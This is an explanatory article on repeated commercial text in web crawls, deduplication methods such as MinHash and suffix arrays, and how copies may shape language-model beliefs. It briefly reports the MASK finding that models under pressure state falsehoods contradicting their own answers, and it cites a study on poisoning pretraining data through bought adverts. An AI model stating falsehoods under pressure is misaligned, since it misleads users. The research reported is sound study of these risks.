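# Near-duplicate commercial text in web crawls and its effect on what language models believe

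## What repeated commercial text is, and what it means for a model to believe something

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on trillions of words, most of them from web crawls, which are bulk copies of public web pages collected by software. Some of those pages carry commercial text, which is written to sell or promote something, such as product pages, reseller listings, press releases and templated adverts. Sellers and their partners publish the same text in many places to reach more people, so a crawl ends up with many copies. A model trained on these copies may learn to recite the text, to treat its claims as true, or to recommend the product, which are different effects.

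Copies affect a model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. *SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) writes this goal as maximizing the sum, over every document in the dataset, of the logarithm of the probability the model gives that document. A document that occurs 900 times contributes the same term 900 times, so any adjustment that makes it more probable raises the sum 900 times as much as it would for a single copy. The sum is the same whether 900 people wrote those words or one person did. Deduplication, finding repeated text and removing or down-weighting the extra copies, changes the weights in this sum. Ordinary deduplication gives one copy a weight of 1 and the others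 0, while SoftDedup keeps every copy and lowers the weight of text that resembles much of the rest of the dataset.

### From web page to training data

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the full process behind one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The researchers started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, the best-known public web crawl, and extracted the readable text from each page's HTML. Filters dropped pages that came from blocklisted spam or adult sites, had extreme lengths, were full of symbols or internal repetition, contained stock spam phrases, or were not in English. This cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Separate deduplication passes then removed exact copies of documents, near-copies, and long passages repeated across otherwise different documents. About 9.7 billion documents remained, a quarter of those that had passed the filters.

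None of those filters tests whether a page is meant to sell something, and a fluent product page of ordinary length can pass them all. Text extraction does not help much either. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same extraction tool to remove headers, footers and advertising around the main text, but the main text of a product page is the sales copy.

After deduplication, the Olmo researchers sorted the documents by topic and quality and chose how often to use each group, repeating some documents that scored well. In explaining why they removed the original repetition first, they cite earlier work in which a high number of copies was a weak sign of good quality. People do copy text worth copying, but the number of copies of a sales text probably depends more on the seller's distribution network than on the text itself.

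### How one seller's text multiplies

A manufacturer's product description often reaches shops through a company that distributes product data. Icecat, one such company, advertises in *Global Content Syndication* that it delivers a brand's specifications and marketing text to all the brand's resellers and marketplaces in a unified format, and it claims more than 100,000 e-commerce users. Many online shops could receive such text. Primpeli and Bizer (2021), in *[ANN] WDC Product Data Corpus V.2020 released*, reported 98 million product offers on 603,000 websites, but they grouped offers by product and did not measure copied wording.

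Affiliates, site owners who earn a commission on the sales they refer, add more copies. In its spam policies for web search, Google uses the term "thin affiliation" for sites that copy descriptions and reviews from the merchant, often with one template across several domains or languages. The policies also cover people who republish someone else's page with synonyms swapped in, and sellers who make a nearly identical page for every city or region. Google may rank such pages lower or leave them out of its results, but they stay on the web, where a crawler can save them.

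Customers pay press release services to have the same text copied across many sites. PR Newswire's *Amplify Your News With the Reach, Visibility and Engagement It Deserves*, a page that sells the service, advertises a syndication network that reaches more than 9,000 websites and digital outlets, though the number of pages that carry any particular release may be far smaller. Crawlers also add copies over time by returning to the same page and saving it again, sometimes with a small update.

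### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

Not all of these copies look alike to a computer. Take an invented kettle, the Halden K2, and three versions of its description.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The Halden K2 is the quietest kettle on the market. Buy it in Leeds for £49 and boil a litre of water in two minutes. |
| Near-duplicate | The Halden K2 is the quietest kettle on the market. Buy it in Bristol for £45 and boil a litre of water in two minutes. |
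| Semantic duplicate | No kettle on sale makes less noise than Halden's K2, which needs about 120 seconds to bring a litre of water to the boil. |

A shop that copies the original text unchanged creates an exact duplicate, which a program can find by comparing characters. A near-duplicate differs from the original only in small details, such as a place, a price or a product name. A semantic duplicate makes the same claims in different words.

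Near-duplicates of this sort are common in real crawls. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found pairs of adverts for Condor flights in C4, a cleaned dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The adverts differed only in details such as the countries, airports, starting month and number of flights a week.

The usual way to catch such pairs is to estimate their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct word sequences the two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. The original kettle text has 25 words and so 21 five-word sequences. Changing "Leeds" and "£49" alters 7 of them, so the two versions share 14 of 28 distinct sequences. Their similarity is 0.5, although a shopper would call them the same advert. A method that looks for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75, the setting the Olmo researchers used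 for academic PDFs, would usually miss this pair. The semantic duplicate shares no five-word sequence with the original.

Swapping a few words is much less likely to make deduplication miss a longer page. But Li and colleagues found that templated pages, such as salary calculators for each US state, do remain after deduplication in practice, in groups of up to hundreds of thousands of documents.

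### Reciting, believing and endorsing

If many copies of the kettle text survive all this and a model trains on them, three things might follow. People often confuse them.

The model might recite the text. Memorization here means only the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests for it by giving a model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it produces the exact ending. It separately tests whether the model can answer questions about facts it has seen only in documents. Models very often learn a fact without memorizing any passage that contains it, and the conditions that favour learning the fact may not favour memorizing the passage. A model could also complete the Halden slogan perfectly and still name another kettle when asked which is quietest.

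That second question concerns belief. Whether a program can believe anything in the full human sense is a matter for philosophers, but there is a narrower notion that researchers can measure: a stable preference for one answer over a competing one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, pair each question with a true answer and a plausible false one, and compute

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer),

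where p is the probability the model gives to an answer after reading the question. For an answer of several tokens they add up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. A positive result means that the model prefers the truth. One of their questions is which animal runs the fastest, with "cheetah" against "tiger". If a model gave "cheetah" a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.2, the difference would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With the two probabilities swapped it would be −1.1.

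The measure compares only two answers, so probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 1.1, even though such a model puts nearly all its probability on other answers. Each extra token can only lower an answer's total, so the comparison is fairest between answers of similar length. The measure also applies only to claims that have a true answer, at least in principle, such as "quietest kettle on the market". Much sales copy, such as "a kettle you will love", has none.

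The answer to one question is also weak evidence of a *stable* preference. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore check whether a model uses a false claim in related tasks, whether it keeps asserting the claim when challenged, and whether the claim produces internal activity like that produced by true statements. These checks can give conflicting results, as they did for a model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

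Endorsement, which is what a customer would notice, means that the assistant affirms the claim or recommends the kettle. It depends not only on belief but also on the instructions in the conversation and on post-training, the later stage that turns a base model (the product of pretraining) into an assistant. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates belief from endorsement by pressuring a model to state a falsehood and then asking about the same proposition three times without the pressure. Under pressure, many leading models of the time contradicted their own unpressured answers. An endorsement doesn't establish a belief either. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) doesn't claim that models believe what they are told about their own situation, because its tests there covered only behaviour, and a model may act on a statement merely because it goes along with what it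 was told.

Preferences also vary in strength. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements are true, so that about 70 percent of the statements it gives 70 percent are true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining tends to produce calibrated base models. However, they measure calibration against the training text, by comparing the probability a model gives to a set of statements with the share those statements have in the training distribution. Their proof also assumes that this distribution contains no errors. Real crawls contain many, so a model could match its text closely and be wrong wherever the text is wrong.

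A model may be less well calibrated after post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that models trained by next-token prediction will be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but does not predict this after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and says instruction tuning harms calibration, even where accuracy improves.

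### Nine hundred copies of one claim

Suppose Halden claims in a press release that the K2 is the quietest kettle on the market. The claim is copied on 900 reseller pages, while 100 reviewers, working independently, each publish a page denying it. Suppose also that every page has equal weight in training and that the model only matches frequencies. If the model assigns the claim probability p, these pages contribute 900 log p + 100 log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood that training maximizes. This is largest when 900/p = 100/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9.

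Deduplication changes the answer without changing a single fact about kettles. The last column assumes that the reviewers are right.

| Copies of the release left in training | Pages denying it | Probability of the claim | log p(true) − log p(false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 90% | −2.2 |
| 180 | 100 | about 64% | −0.6 |
| 1 | 100 | about 1% | 4.6 |

The middle row is the most worrying. Deduplication has removed 720 of the 900 copies but missed 180, perhaps because resellers changed a price or a shop name, and the false claim still has better than even odds. Deduplication would have to remove more than 800 copies to bring it below even odds.

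Real models do not match the frequencies in their training text so closely. When half the statements in Churina and colleagues' training text were false, their models favored the false claim only 27 to 33 percent of the time.

The strength of the evidence for a claim depends on how many sources established it independently and how reliable each one is. None of the three percentages measures this, and even a model that did match frequencies would not be weighing evidence. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) works this out for databases that disagree, using an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers and two of the sources have copied from a third. A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. Removing the copiers and giving more weight to the more accurate sources gets all five right.

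For a yes-or-no claim that starts at even odds, their formula multiplies the odds of an answer by A/(1 − A) for each independent source that gives it, where A is the probability that the source is right. A pure copy adds nothing, though a reseller who tested the kettle before reprinting the release would add some evidence. If Halden is right about its own products 90 percent of the time, its release multiplies the odds in favour of its claim by 9, whether it appears on one page or on 900. If the hundred reviewers each measured the noise themselves, and each is right just 55 percent of the time, together they multiply the odds against the claim by roughly 500 million. The 1 percent that the model reached with a single copy is then far too high.

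But suppose the reviewers measured nothing, and all hundred paraphrased one blogger who is right 60 percent of the time. Their pages are then semantic duplicates, which a comparison of word sequences would not remove. Together they multiply the odds against Halden's claim by only 1.5. The odds in its favor are then 9 to 1.5, or about 86 percent, with the same number of pages on each side.

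## Counts of repeated and commercial text in crawled datasets

The Halden kettle and its 900 copied pages are fictional. Replacing them with real figures requires measuring how much of a crawl is sales text and how many copies of each piece the crawl contains. Researchers who audit training datasets have measured both, though mostly in separate studies. Their figures depend heavily on what they count as a copy and how much the dataset had already been cleaned.

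### How much of the text repeats

The best-known counts come from Lee and colleagues, who examined four English datasets in 2021. C4 and RealNews came from Common Crawl, with RealNews limited to pages from news sites. Wiki-40B contains Wikipedia articles, and LM1B contains single sentences of news commentary.

They counted repetition in two ways. They treated two documents as near-duplicates if their five-word sequences had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 and if turning one document into the other took fewer edits than a fifth of the number of tokens in the longer one. Separately, they counted the tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one document.

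| Dataset | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The second count can detect text that a seller pastes into otherwise different pages, such as a returns policy. It is low for LM1B because 90 percent of the documents there are shorter than 50 tokens and so could not match. It also misses short sales copy. The Halden description has only 25 words, so if 900 shops pasted it into pages that had nothing else in common, neither column would include those copies.

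Many of the near-duplicates in RealNews are articles that several news sites published with slightly different formatting. The study's method would also detect syndicated press releases, but the study did not count those separately.

The figures for C4 and RealNews also leave out copies removed in earlier cleaning. C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs, and RealNews's developers had dropped any article whose first 100 characters matched those of another. The 3.04 percent for C4 therefore measures only what a simple method missed, and is a poor measure of how repetitive the web itself was.

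Datasets without such cleaning can contain many exact duplicates. In *What's in My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues searched ten datasets for exact duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each document's full text and looking for matches. They found none in C4. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open dataset that imitates the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, had an exact copy, as did about half of the 2.3 billion image captions in LAION-2B-en. The share in The Pile was over 60 percent, but its developers had deliberately included some sources more than once.

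Removing the extra copies from a dataset shrinks it by less than its share of duplicates, because one copy of each text remains. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion captions, just over half the dataset, are duplicates, and they fall into 342 million groups of identical texts. Keeping one caption from each group would remove about 908 million captions, or 39 percent of the dataset.

C4 comes from a single monthly crawl, while the Olmo 3 researchers combined 104 snapshots, so the three quarters they removed do not mean that the web had become 25 times as repetitive as C4. Their total also does not separate one seller's text on many sites from one page that a crawler saved many times.

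### What the repeated text looks like

Repetition in C4 is very uneven. Lee and colleagues grouped its near-duplicates into clusters, putting two documents in the same cluster if a chain of matching pairs connected them. About 1.8 million clusters contained two documents each. Another 280 contained more than 5,000 each, for a total of at least 1.6 million documents, and the largest cluster contained 250,933.

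The researchers read samples and found that software had generated much of the near-duplicate text in C4 by filling templates with the names of places, businesses and products. The Condor flight adverts are one example. SpotHero, a parking service, used the same paragraph to offer parking near the restaurants Pop Tacos and Il Sole. A site that compares medical prices used the same words to describe a hospital in Brooklyn and one in Morristown, including that each "is committed to providing outstanding patient care". This praise carries no information about either hospital because it stays the same whichever name is inserted.

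The parking and hospital pairs had an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8, the lowest that still counted as a near-duplicate. If the names filled into the templates had been slightly longer, these pairs would not have been counted. The counts of templated text in C4 are therefore minimums, and they are probably least complete for short adverts.

The most repeated passage in the study is 61 words long and occurs 61,036 times in C4's training portion. It contains an invitation to use "some or all of these design in your wedding" and a promise that the result will amaze people. It reads like filler from a gallery of decorating pictures. It sounds like an advert but names no product or seller, and the researchers did not classify it as promotional. A notice about downloading desktop wallpaper occurs 40,340 times.

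The paper's examples that are more recognizable as sales copy have lower counts. A repair company's instructions for sending in equipment occur 5,900 times, an estate agent's appeal to home buyers 5,358 times, a florist's get-well message 479 times, and a plumber's emergency offer 56 times. These examples were selected, not ranked, so they can't show which kinds of text repeat most. But they do show why the number of copies is a poor guide to what a model might come to believe. The wedding passage has ten times as many copies as the repair text but claims almost nothing, while the repair text makes a claim that someone could check, that repairs normally take five to seven business days.

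Elazar and colleagues found the same mixture at the top of their lists. The most frequent duplicate in OSCAR, another dataset built from Common Crawl, was a notice that visitors must register before logging in, with 1.8 million copies. In RedPajama it was a template for citing plant names. LAION-2B-en was the only dataset whose top duplicates included product descriptions. Its origin is unusually commercial, since about 6 percent of its entries came from the servers of Shopify, which hosts online shops. Developers have used it mainly to train image generators.

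Elazar and colleagues also found near-duplicates that their fingerprints could not detect, by plotting the number of documents of each length and looking for suspicious peaks. In C4, they traced peaks to a phone lookup site with a nearly identical page for every number, and to large sets of pages that rearranged the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

The most direct evidence linking repeated text to commerce is a list by Lee and colleagues of C4 domains on which every page was a near-duplicate. Judging by their addresses, these include a jewellery outlet, a seller of American football jerseys, a quilting shop and an insurance agency in Miami. The researchers note that such sites tend to sell many similar products, though the list also includes what appears to be a wiki. The listed sites account for only about 21,000 of the roughly 11 million C4 documents that have a near-duplicate,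 so the list does not show that most repeated text is commercial.

### How much of the text sells something

Measuring sales text directly requires sorting pages by purpose. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a Common Crawl dataset of 200 billion tokens into 24 page formats. They had a large language model label 80,000 pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. Where the large model was confident, the small model's labels matched its labels 91.8 percent of the time.

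Product pages made up 11.5 percent of the dataset, more than any other format except personal blogs. Two other formats also contain promotional text: organizational news, which includes press releases and company blog posts, and a format that covers spam and short adverts. Together, the three formats made up 17.1 percent of the dataset.

That total is a rough estimate of the amount of commercial text. It includes some noncommercial text, because the definition of a product page covers university course descriptions and organizational news covers announcements by government agencies and charities. It also leaves out some commercial text, because each page receives only one label. A blogger's paid recommendation of a kettle would probably be labeled a personal blog, and a "ten best kettles" article full of affiliate links would probably be labeled a listicle.

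In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted text from HPLT v2, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, by register, meaning a variety of language used in a particular situation. In the deduplicated English part, about 421 billion tokens belonged to the Informational Persuasion register, which covers advertisements and commercial sites, compared with 416 billion tokens of opinionated writing. A document can have several registers or none, so the count can't be converted directly into a share of the dataset.

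### How filtering changes the share

After deduplication, many developers score each page for quality and train only on the best. Wettig and colleagues tested two such filters. The FineWeb-Edu model rates a page's educational value, and the DCLM classifier favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Page format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM classifier |
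|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organizational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and adverts | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

These are shares of a much smaller dataset, because the researchers kept only about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens. Each filter kept about 15 percent of the text overall, but FineWeb-Edu kept only about 5 percent of the text on product pages and the DCLM classifier about 4 percent. Neither filter was designed to find adverts, so they treat commercial text unevenly. FineWeb-Edu kept organizational news at close to the average rate, so a company's press release may be much more likely to be kept than its product page. The DCLM classifier removed a larger share of the text on product pages than on pages of spam and adverts.

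Developers have a practical reason to accept this loss. Myntti and colleagues trained a separate small model on each register and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained only on Informational Persuasion was among the three worst. But none of the benchmarks has questions about products, so a developer building a shopping assistant might choose differently.

Cruder filters also remove a lot of sales text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner, three quarters of them belonging to organizations. It groups the sites by topic and applies a set of rules that Google DeepMind developed for its Gopher model to one other page from each site, chosen at random. These rules, which resemble the Olmo 3 filters, removed 47 percent of pages from women's fashion sites and 40 percent from a group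 of online stores, but only 19 percent from legal sites.

Lucy and colleagues read pages from the store and fashion groups and found that those with low scores from English-detection filters were often lists of product names and specifications, which had probably made more sense next to pictures. Such pages contain little that a model could believe beyond the specifications. Persuasive copy in full sentences is more likely to pass the filters, so filtering may reduce the amount of text from shops while raising the proportion of it that promotes a product. Lucy and colleagues did not test this, and their sample leaves out every shop without an "about" page.

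Even after the stricter of Wettig and colleagues' two filters, a large training set can still contain a lot of sales text. If product pages made up 2.8 percent of a trillion-token training set, they would supply 28 billion tokens.

### Why banner adverts are mostly absent

Little of this text comes from the adverts that advertising networks place around articles on the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an attacker could plant text in training data by buying adverts. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts.

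Common Crawl misses most of these adverts because it saves each page as the server sends it, with an empty slot and a short program to fill it. When someone opens the page, their browser runs the program, which starts an automatic auction, and the winner's advert fills the slot. Common Crawl never runs the program, so 92.9 percent of the slots in its copies were empty placeholders. Another 6.9 percent were signs of advertising that the researchers could not classify, and the remaining 0.15 percent were image banners.

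Some crawlers run the programs on a page, so Graf and colleagues visited 10,000 of the pages again with an automated browser. Most advert slots now filled, but three quarters of them held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the text of the page. About 6 percent contained text in the page itself. The researchers inspected this text by hand and found that none of it came from an advertiser. Two thirds was links that Google shows when it has no advert to place, and the rest was stray program code.

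They left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and adverts that the site's owner places directly, because an attacker could not easily buy these in bulk. A crawler can save such text like any other part of the page. So the commercial text that matters for training is mainly what sellers, their partners and paid writers put into the page itself, and a filter that looks for advertising networks' code would miss it.

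### Counting copies and sales text together

Lee and colleagues did not sort the copies they counted by purpose, and Wettig and colleagues removed copies before sorting pages by purpose, so multiplying their results does not give the amount of copied sales text. If a single dataset had a near-duplicate rate of 3.04 percent and a product-page share of 11.5 percent, and the two were unrelated, 0.35 percent of its documents would be product pages with a near-duplicate. But the true figure could be anything from zero to 3.04 percent, so between none and about a quarter of the product pages could have copies. The templates and shops in C4 suggest that sales pages have more copies than average, but not how many more.

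The measured share of commercial text also depends on whether it is counted before or after deduplication. For example, a crawl of 200 pages might contain 100 different blog posts and 100 product pages made from 20 texts with five copies each. Sales text would make up half of the crawl before deduplication, but only 17 percent (20 of 120 pages) after perfect deduplication. Wettig and colleagues' 11.5 percent was measured after deduplication, which makes it more useful for predicting what a model will learn, provided that deduplication worked. If deduplication missed templated pages, their copies are still included in the 11.5 percent and are not marked as copies.

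Both groups have released their code, so a researcher could label the pages of a crawl by format before deduplication and then compare cluster sizes across formats. Counting the independent sources for a claim would also require finding out who wrote the pages in each cluster. A cluster of 5,000 pages might come from one shop with 5,000 products or from 5,000 shops that sell the same kettle. Only the second gives a model 5,000 copies of the same claim about the same product, and the manufacturer may have written all of them.

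## Exact and fuzzy deduplication compared

A press release on 900 reseller pages might enter a training set as anywhere from one to 900 documents, depending on how the developer looks for copies. Exact methods find only identical text. Fuzzy methods also find near-duplicates, but often miss short listings in which each shop has changed a few details.

### Hashing whole documents

Elazar and colleagues found exact duplicates using hashes, short numerical fingerprints that are always the same for identical texts and almost always different for different ones. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes a dataset for Nordic languages whose developers hashed each document in order and removed any whose hash had already appeared. Their later fuzzy step would have found most of these copies anyway, but fuzzy deduplication needs much more computing time and memory, so they removed the exact copies first.

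One changed character produces a completely different hash, so exact deduplication misses a copy in which a shop has changed only the price. *CCNet* (2019), a pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl, partly solves this problem by converting each paragraph to lower case, stripping punctuation and accents, and replacing numbers with a placeholder before it computes the hash. Two copies of the Halden kettle text that differed only in price would then have matching hashes, but changing Leeds to Bristol in one of them would still make the hashes differ.

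### Finding repeated passages

Sellers also paste the same passage into otherwise different pages. Lee and colleagues look for such passages with a suffix array, an index of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the suffix that runs from that position to the end. The sorted suffixes of "banana" are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Because "ana" occurs twice in the word, two suffixes begin with it, and sorting puts them next to each other.

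The researchers joined all the documents in a dataset into one long text, sorted its suffixes into a suffix array and compared each suffix with its neighbor. When two neighbors began with the same 50 or more tokens, the researchers removed the repeated passage from one of the two documents. Building the suffix array for C4 took less than 12 hours on a single machine with 96 processor cores.

The 50-token minimum is deliberately cautious. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language. The researchers found no false positives in a sample of 25-token matches but still doubled the length, which means missing more short sales copy.

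A much lower minimum creates the opposite problem of removing too much. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tests a rule that marks a document as a duplicate if it shares even one 13-token sequence with another document. This rule would catch many edited copies of a product listing, but it could also remove an independent review that quotes Halden's claim to dispute it.

Removing passages can also separate a claim from its source. Lee and colleagues warn that attribution text often repeats across documents, so deduplication might delete the attribution and leave the content. An affiliate site's notice that it earns a commission could be lost the same way. If the notice is long enough and appears on every page, a suffix array will find it, and a model may then train on the site's praise for a product without the disclosure.

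### Estimating similarity with MinHash

Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact duplicates because a program has to measure how similar documents are, and there are too many pairs to compare directly. The 12.8 billion web documents left in *Olmo 3* after exact deduplication form about 80 billion billion pairs. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. *LSHBloom* (2024) calls MinHash, combined with the banding step explained below, by far the most popular way to deduplicate text for language models.

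The program first breaks each document into overlapping sequences, usually of five words. A hash function gives every distinct sequence an effectively random number, and the program stores only the smallest number from each document. Suppose two documents contain 125 distinct sequences between them and share 75. Each of the 125 is equally likely to have the smallest number. If a shared sequence has it, the program stores the same number for both documents. Otherwise, it stores different numbers. The chance that the stored numbers match is therefore 75/125, or 0.6, which is the documents' Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions to give each document a list of numbers, called its signature. The fraction of positions at which two signatures match estimates the documents' similarity.

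Banding then removes the need to compare every pair of signatures. The program divides each signature into r bands of b numbers and treats two documents as a potential match if they agree on all the numbers in at least one band. It can find such documents by sorting, much as it would find identical hashes. If the Jaccard similarity is s, the documents agree on a whole band with probability s^b. They disagree somewhere in every band with probability (1 − s^b)^r, so the chance of a match is

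1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

Longer bands make accidental matches rarer, and more bands give true copies more chances to match. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers, which required 9,000 hash functions. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8, which required 112. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the chance of a match rises from 30 percent at a similarity of 0.7 to 99.5 percent at 0.8. With FineWeb's, it rises from 56 to 92 percent over the same range, so there are more false matches below the cutoff and more missed copies above it. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, accepted the less precise cutoff because it saved so much computation and storage.

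These settings are easy to misread. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes its 9,000 hashes as 20 buckets of 450. If that were literally true, two documents with a similarity of 0.95 would have almost no chance of matching. Hugging Face describes the same setup as 450 buckets of 20, which is almost certainly what the developers meant.

Lee and colleagues compute the true Jaccard similarity of each potential match and reject the pair unless the similarity is above 0.8. They then check the edit similarity of the remaining pairs, which must also exceed 0.8, so turning one document into the other changes fewer than a fifth of the tokens. In FineWeb, which has neither check, two documents count as duplicates if they share one band.

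MinHash and the suffix array find much of the same text. The suffix array found a repeated 50-token passage in 77 percent of the C4 documents that Lee and colleagues removed with MinHash, and none in the other 23 percent.

### A listing with five changed words

Suppose a manufacturer writes a 104-word product listing, which contains 100 five-word sequences. A reseller changes five words that are far apart: the town, the price, the shop's name, the delivery time and the color. Counting each word as a token, the two texts have an edit similarity of 95 percent. But each changed word belongs to five sequences, so 25 of the 100 change. The texts share 75 of their 125 distinct sequences, so their Jaccard similarity is only 0.60.

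The table gives the chance that banding will match the original with copies that contain one to five such changes.

| Words changed | Edit similarity | Jaccard similarity | Match at Lee and colleagues' setting | Match at FineWeb's setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.90 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.82 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.74 | 66% | 73% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.67 | 13% | 43% |
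| 5 | 95% | 0.60 | 1.6% | 21% |

Lee and colleagues' method would catch none of the copies in the last three rows. All of them would easily pass its edit similarity test, but the method never applies that test to them because their true Jaccard similarity is below 0.8.

The suffix array also misses the five-word case. If the changes are evenly spaced, the longest unchanged run is 17 words, well short of 50 tokens.

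The position of the changes matters as much as their number. If the reseller replaces five words in a row, only 9 sequences change, and the similarity is 0.83. Length also matters, since five scattered changes in a 1,000-word article leave a similarity of 0.95, and either setting would almost certainly catch the duplicate. The two versions of the short Halden text, with a similarity of 0.5, would match only 5 percent of the time at FineWeb's setting. Fuzzy deduplication is therefore much better at finding syndicated articles than short product listings made from a template.

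### Linking matches into clusters

These percentages apply to one pair at a time, but each copy of a widely copied listing can match many others. Lee and colleagues and Penedo and colleagues both link documents into clusters through chains of matches and keep only one document from each cluster. A reseller's copy that isn't matched with the original can therefore still be removed if it matches another reseller's copy.

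Linking can make a large difference. If 900 resellers change the same five words and no two choose the same replacements, every pair of listings has a similarity of 0.60 and a 21 percent chance of matching at FineWeb's setting. But all the listings share the same 75 sequences. If all eight numbers in one of a listing's bands come from those sequences, the listing matches every other listing whose numbers in that band also do. A listing has about a 10 percent chance (0.75^8) of meeting this condition in any one band, and a 77 percent chance of meeting it in at least one of the 14 bands.

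So linking would catch about 77 percent of the listings and miss an average of roughly 205 out of 900. In the first section's calculation, 180 remaining copies were enough to give Halden's false claim better than even odds. Linking would probably miss fewer listings from real resellers, because many of them would share a town or a price, making their listings more similar. At Lee and colleagues' setting, banding would also propose many of these pairs, but the check on true similarity would reject all of them.

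Linking matches in a chain can also group documents that have little in common, especially when many pages contain the same boilerplate. For this reason, *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026), a deduplication system from the AI company Zyphra, does not link matches. It keeps one document from each group that shares a band and removes the others. If A and B both match C but not each other, it may keep both A and B. Skipping the linking step would change little for the 900 listings, since nearly all the matches fall into the same few groups.

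### Removing copies that use different words

None of these methods can detect the semantic duplicate of the Halden text, because it shares no five-word sequence with the original. Developers can find such copies with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A program groups documents with similar embeddings, compares the documents within each group, and removes those that are closer to another document than a chosen limit. Yang and colleagues treat this method as a complement to MinHash.

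Deduplicating by meaning can discard evidence. Two people who each measure the kettle's noise and get the same result may write reviews that are as close in meaning as two paraphrases of one press release. An embedding method could reduce either pair to a single document, although the reviews contain two measurements and the paraphrases contain none. It might also treat "the quietest kettle" and "not the quietest kettle" as near-copies, because they share a topic and almost all their words.

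### How developers combine the methods

Large projects usually run the cheapest method first. *Olmo 3* describes three stages:

| Stage | Documents before | Documents after |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing of whole documents | 38.7 billion | 12.8 billion |
| MinHash, with a Jaccard check | 12.8 billion | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion |

The last stage removed few whole documents but cut 14 percent of the remaining text. It used a suffix array to find repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 to 90 English words, and kept at least one copy of each. It also deleted short stretches between two repeated passages, which suits templated adverts in which a product name interrupts long blocks of identical text. This stage would not help with the 104-word listing, because its unchanged passages are all shorter than 500 bytes.

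The first stage compared documents across the whole dataset. To make the next two stages manageable, the researchers split the documents into shards, 32 for MinHash and 57 for the suffix array, and compared only documents within the same shard. If documents go into shards at random, each of the 32 MinHash shards will receive about 28 of 900 near-copies. Even if MinHash finds all the near-copies in each shard, it will leave one per shard, or 32 in total. If 100 pages deny the claim, a model that matched frequencies would give it a probability of 24 percent, compared with 1 percent if only one copy remained.

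Sharding nearly cancels deduplication for small groups of near-copies. Five near-copies would land in an average of 4.7 different shards, so nearly all would survive. The Nordic Pile faced the same trade-off and compared most of its Nordic-language shards with each other, but searched its English data for duplicates only within shards.

*BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a newer pipeline. Exact hashing reduced 245 billion web pages to 97 billion documents. The developers then sorted these into mathematics, code, science, other English text and non-English text, and searched each group for near-duplicates. They used MinHash to find candidate pairs and edit similarity to confirm or reject them. This second stage removed 52.6 percent of the tokens, excluding non-English text, while Olmo 3's fuzzy stage removed 23 percent of documents. The two percentages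 are not directly comparable, because one counts tokens and the other counts documents, and they come from different collections.

Beam's pipeline, as the report describes it, has no separate requirement for Jaccard similarity after MinHash. If MinHash selected the listing with five changed words as a candidate, its edit similarity of 95 percent would probably confirm the match. But the edit check can't recover a pair that banding has missed.

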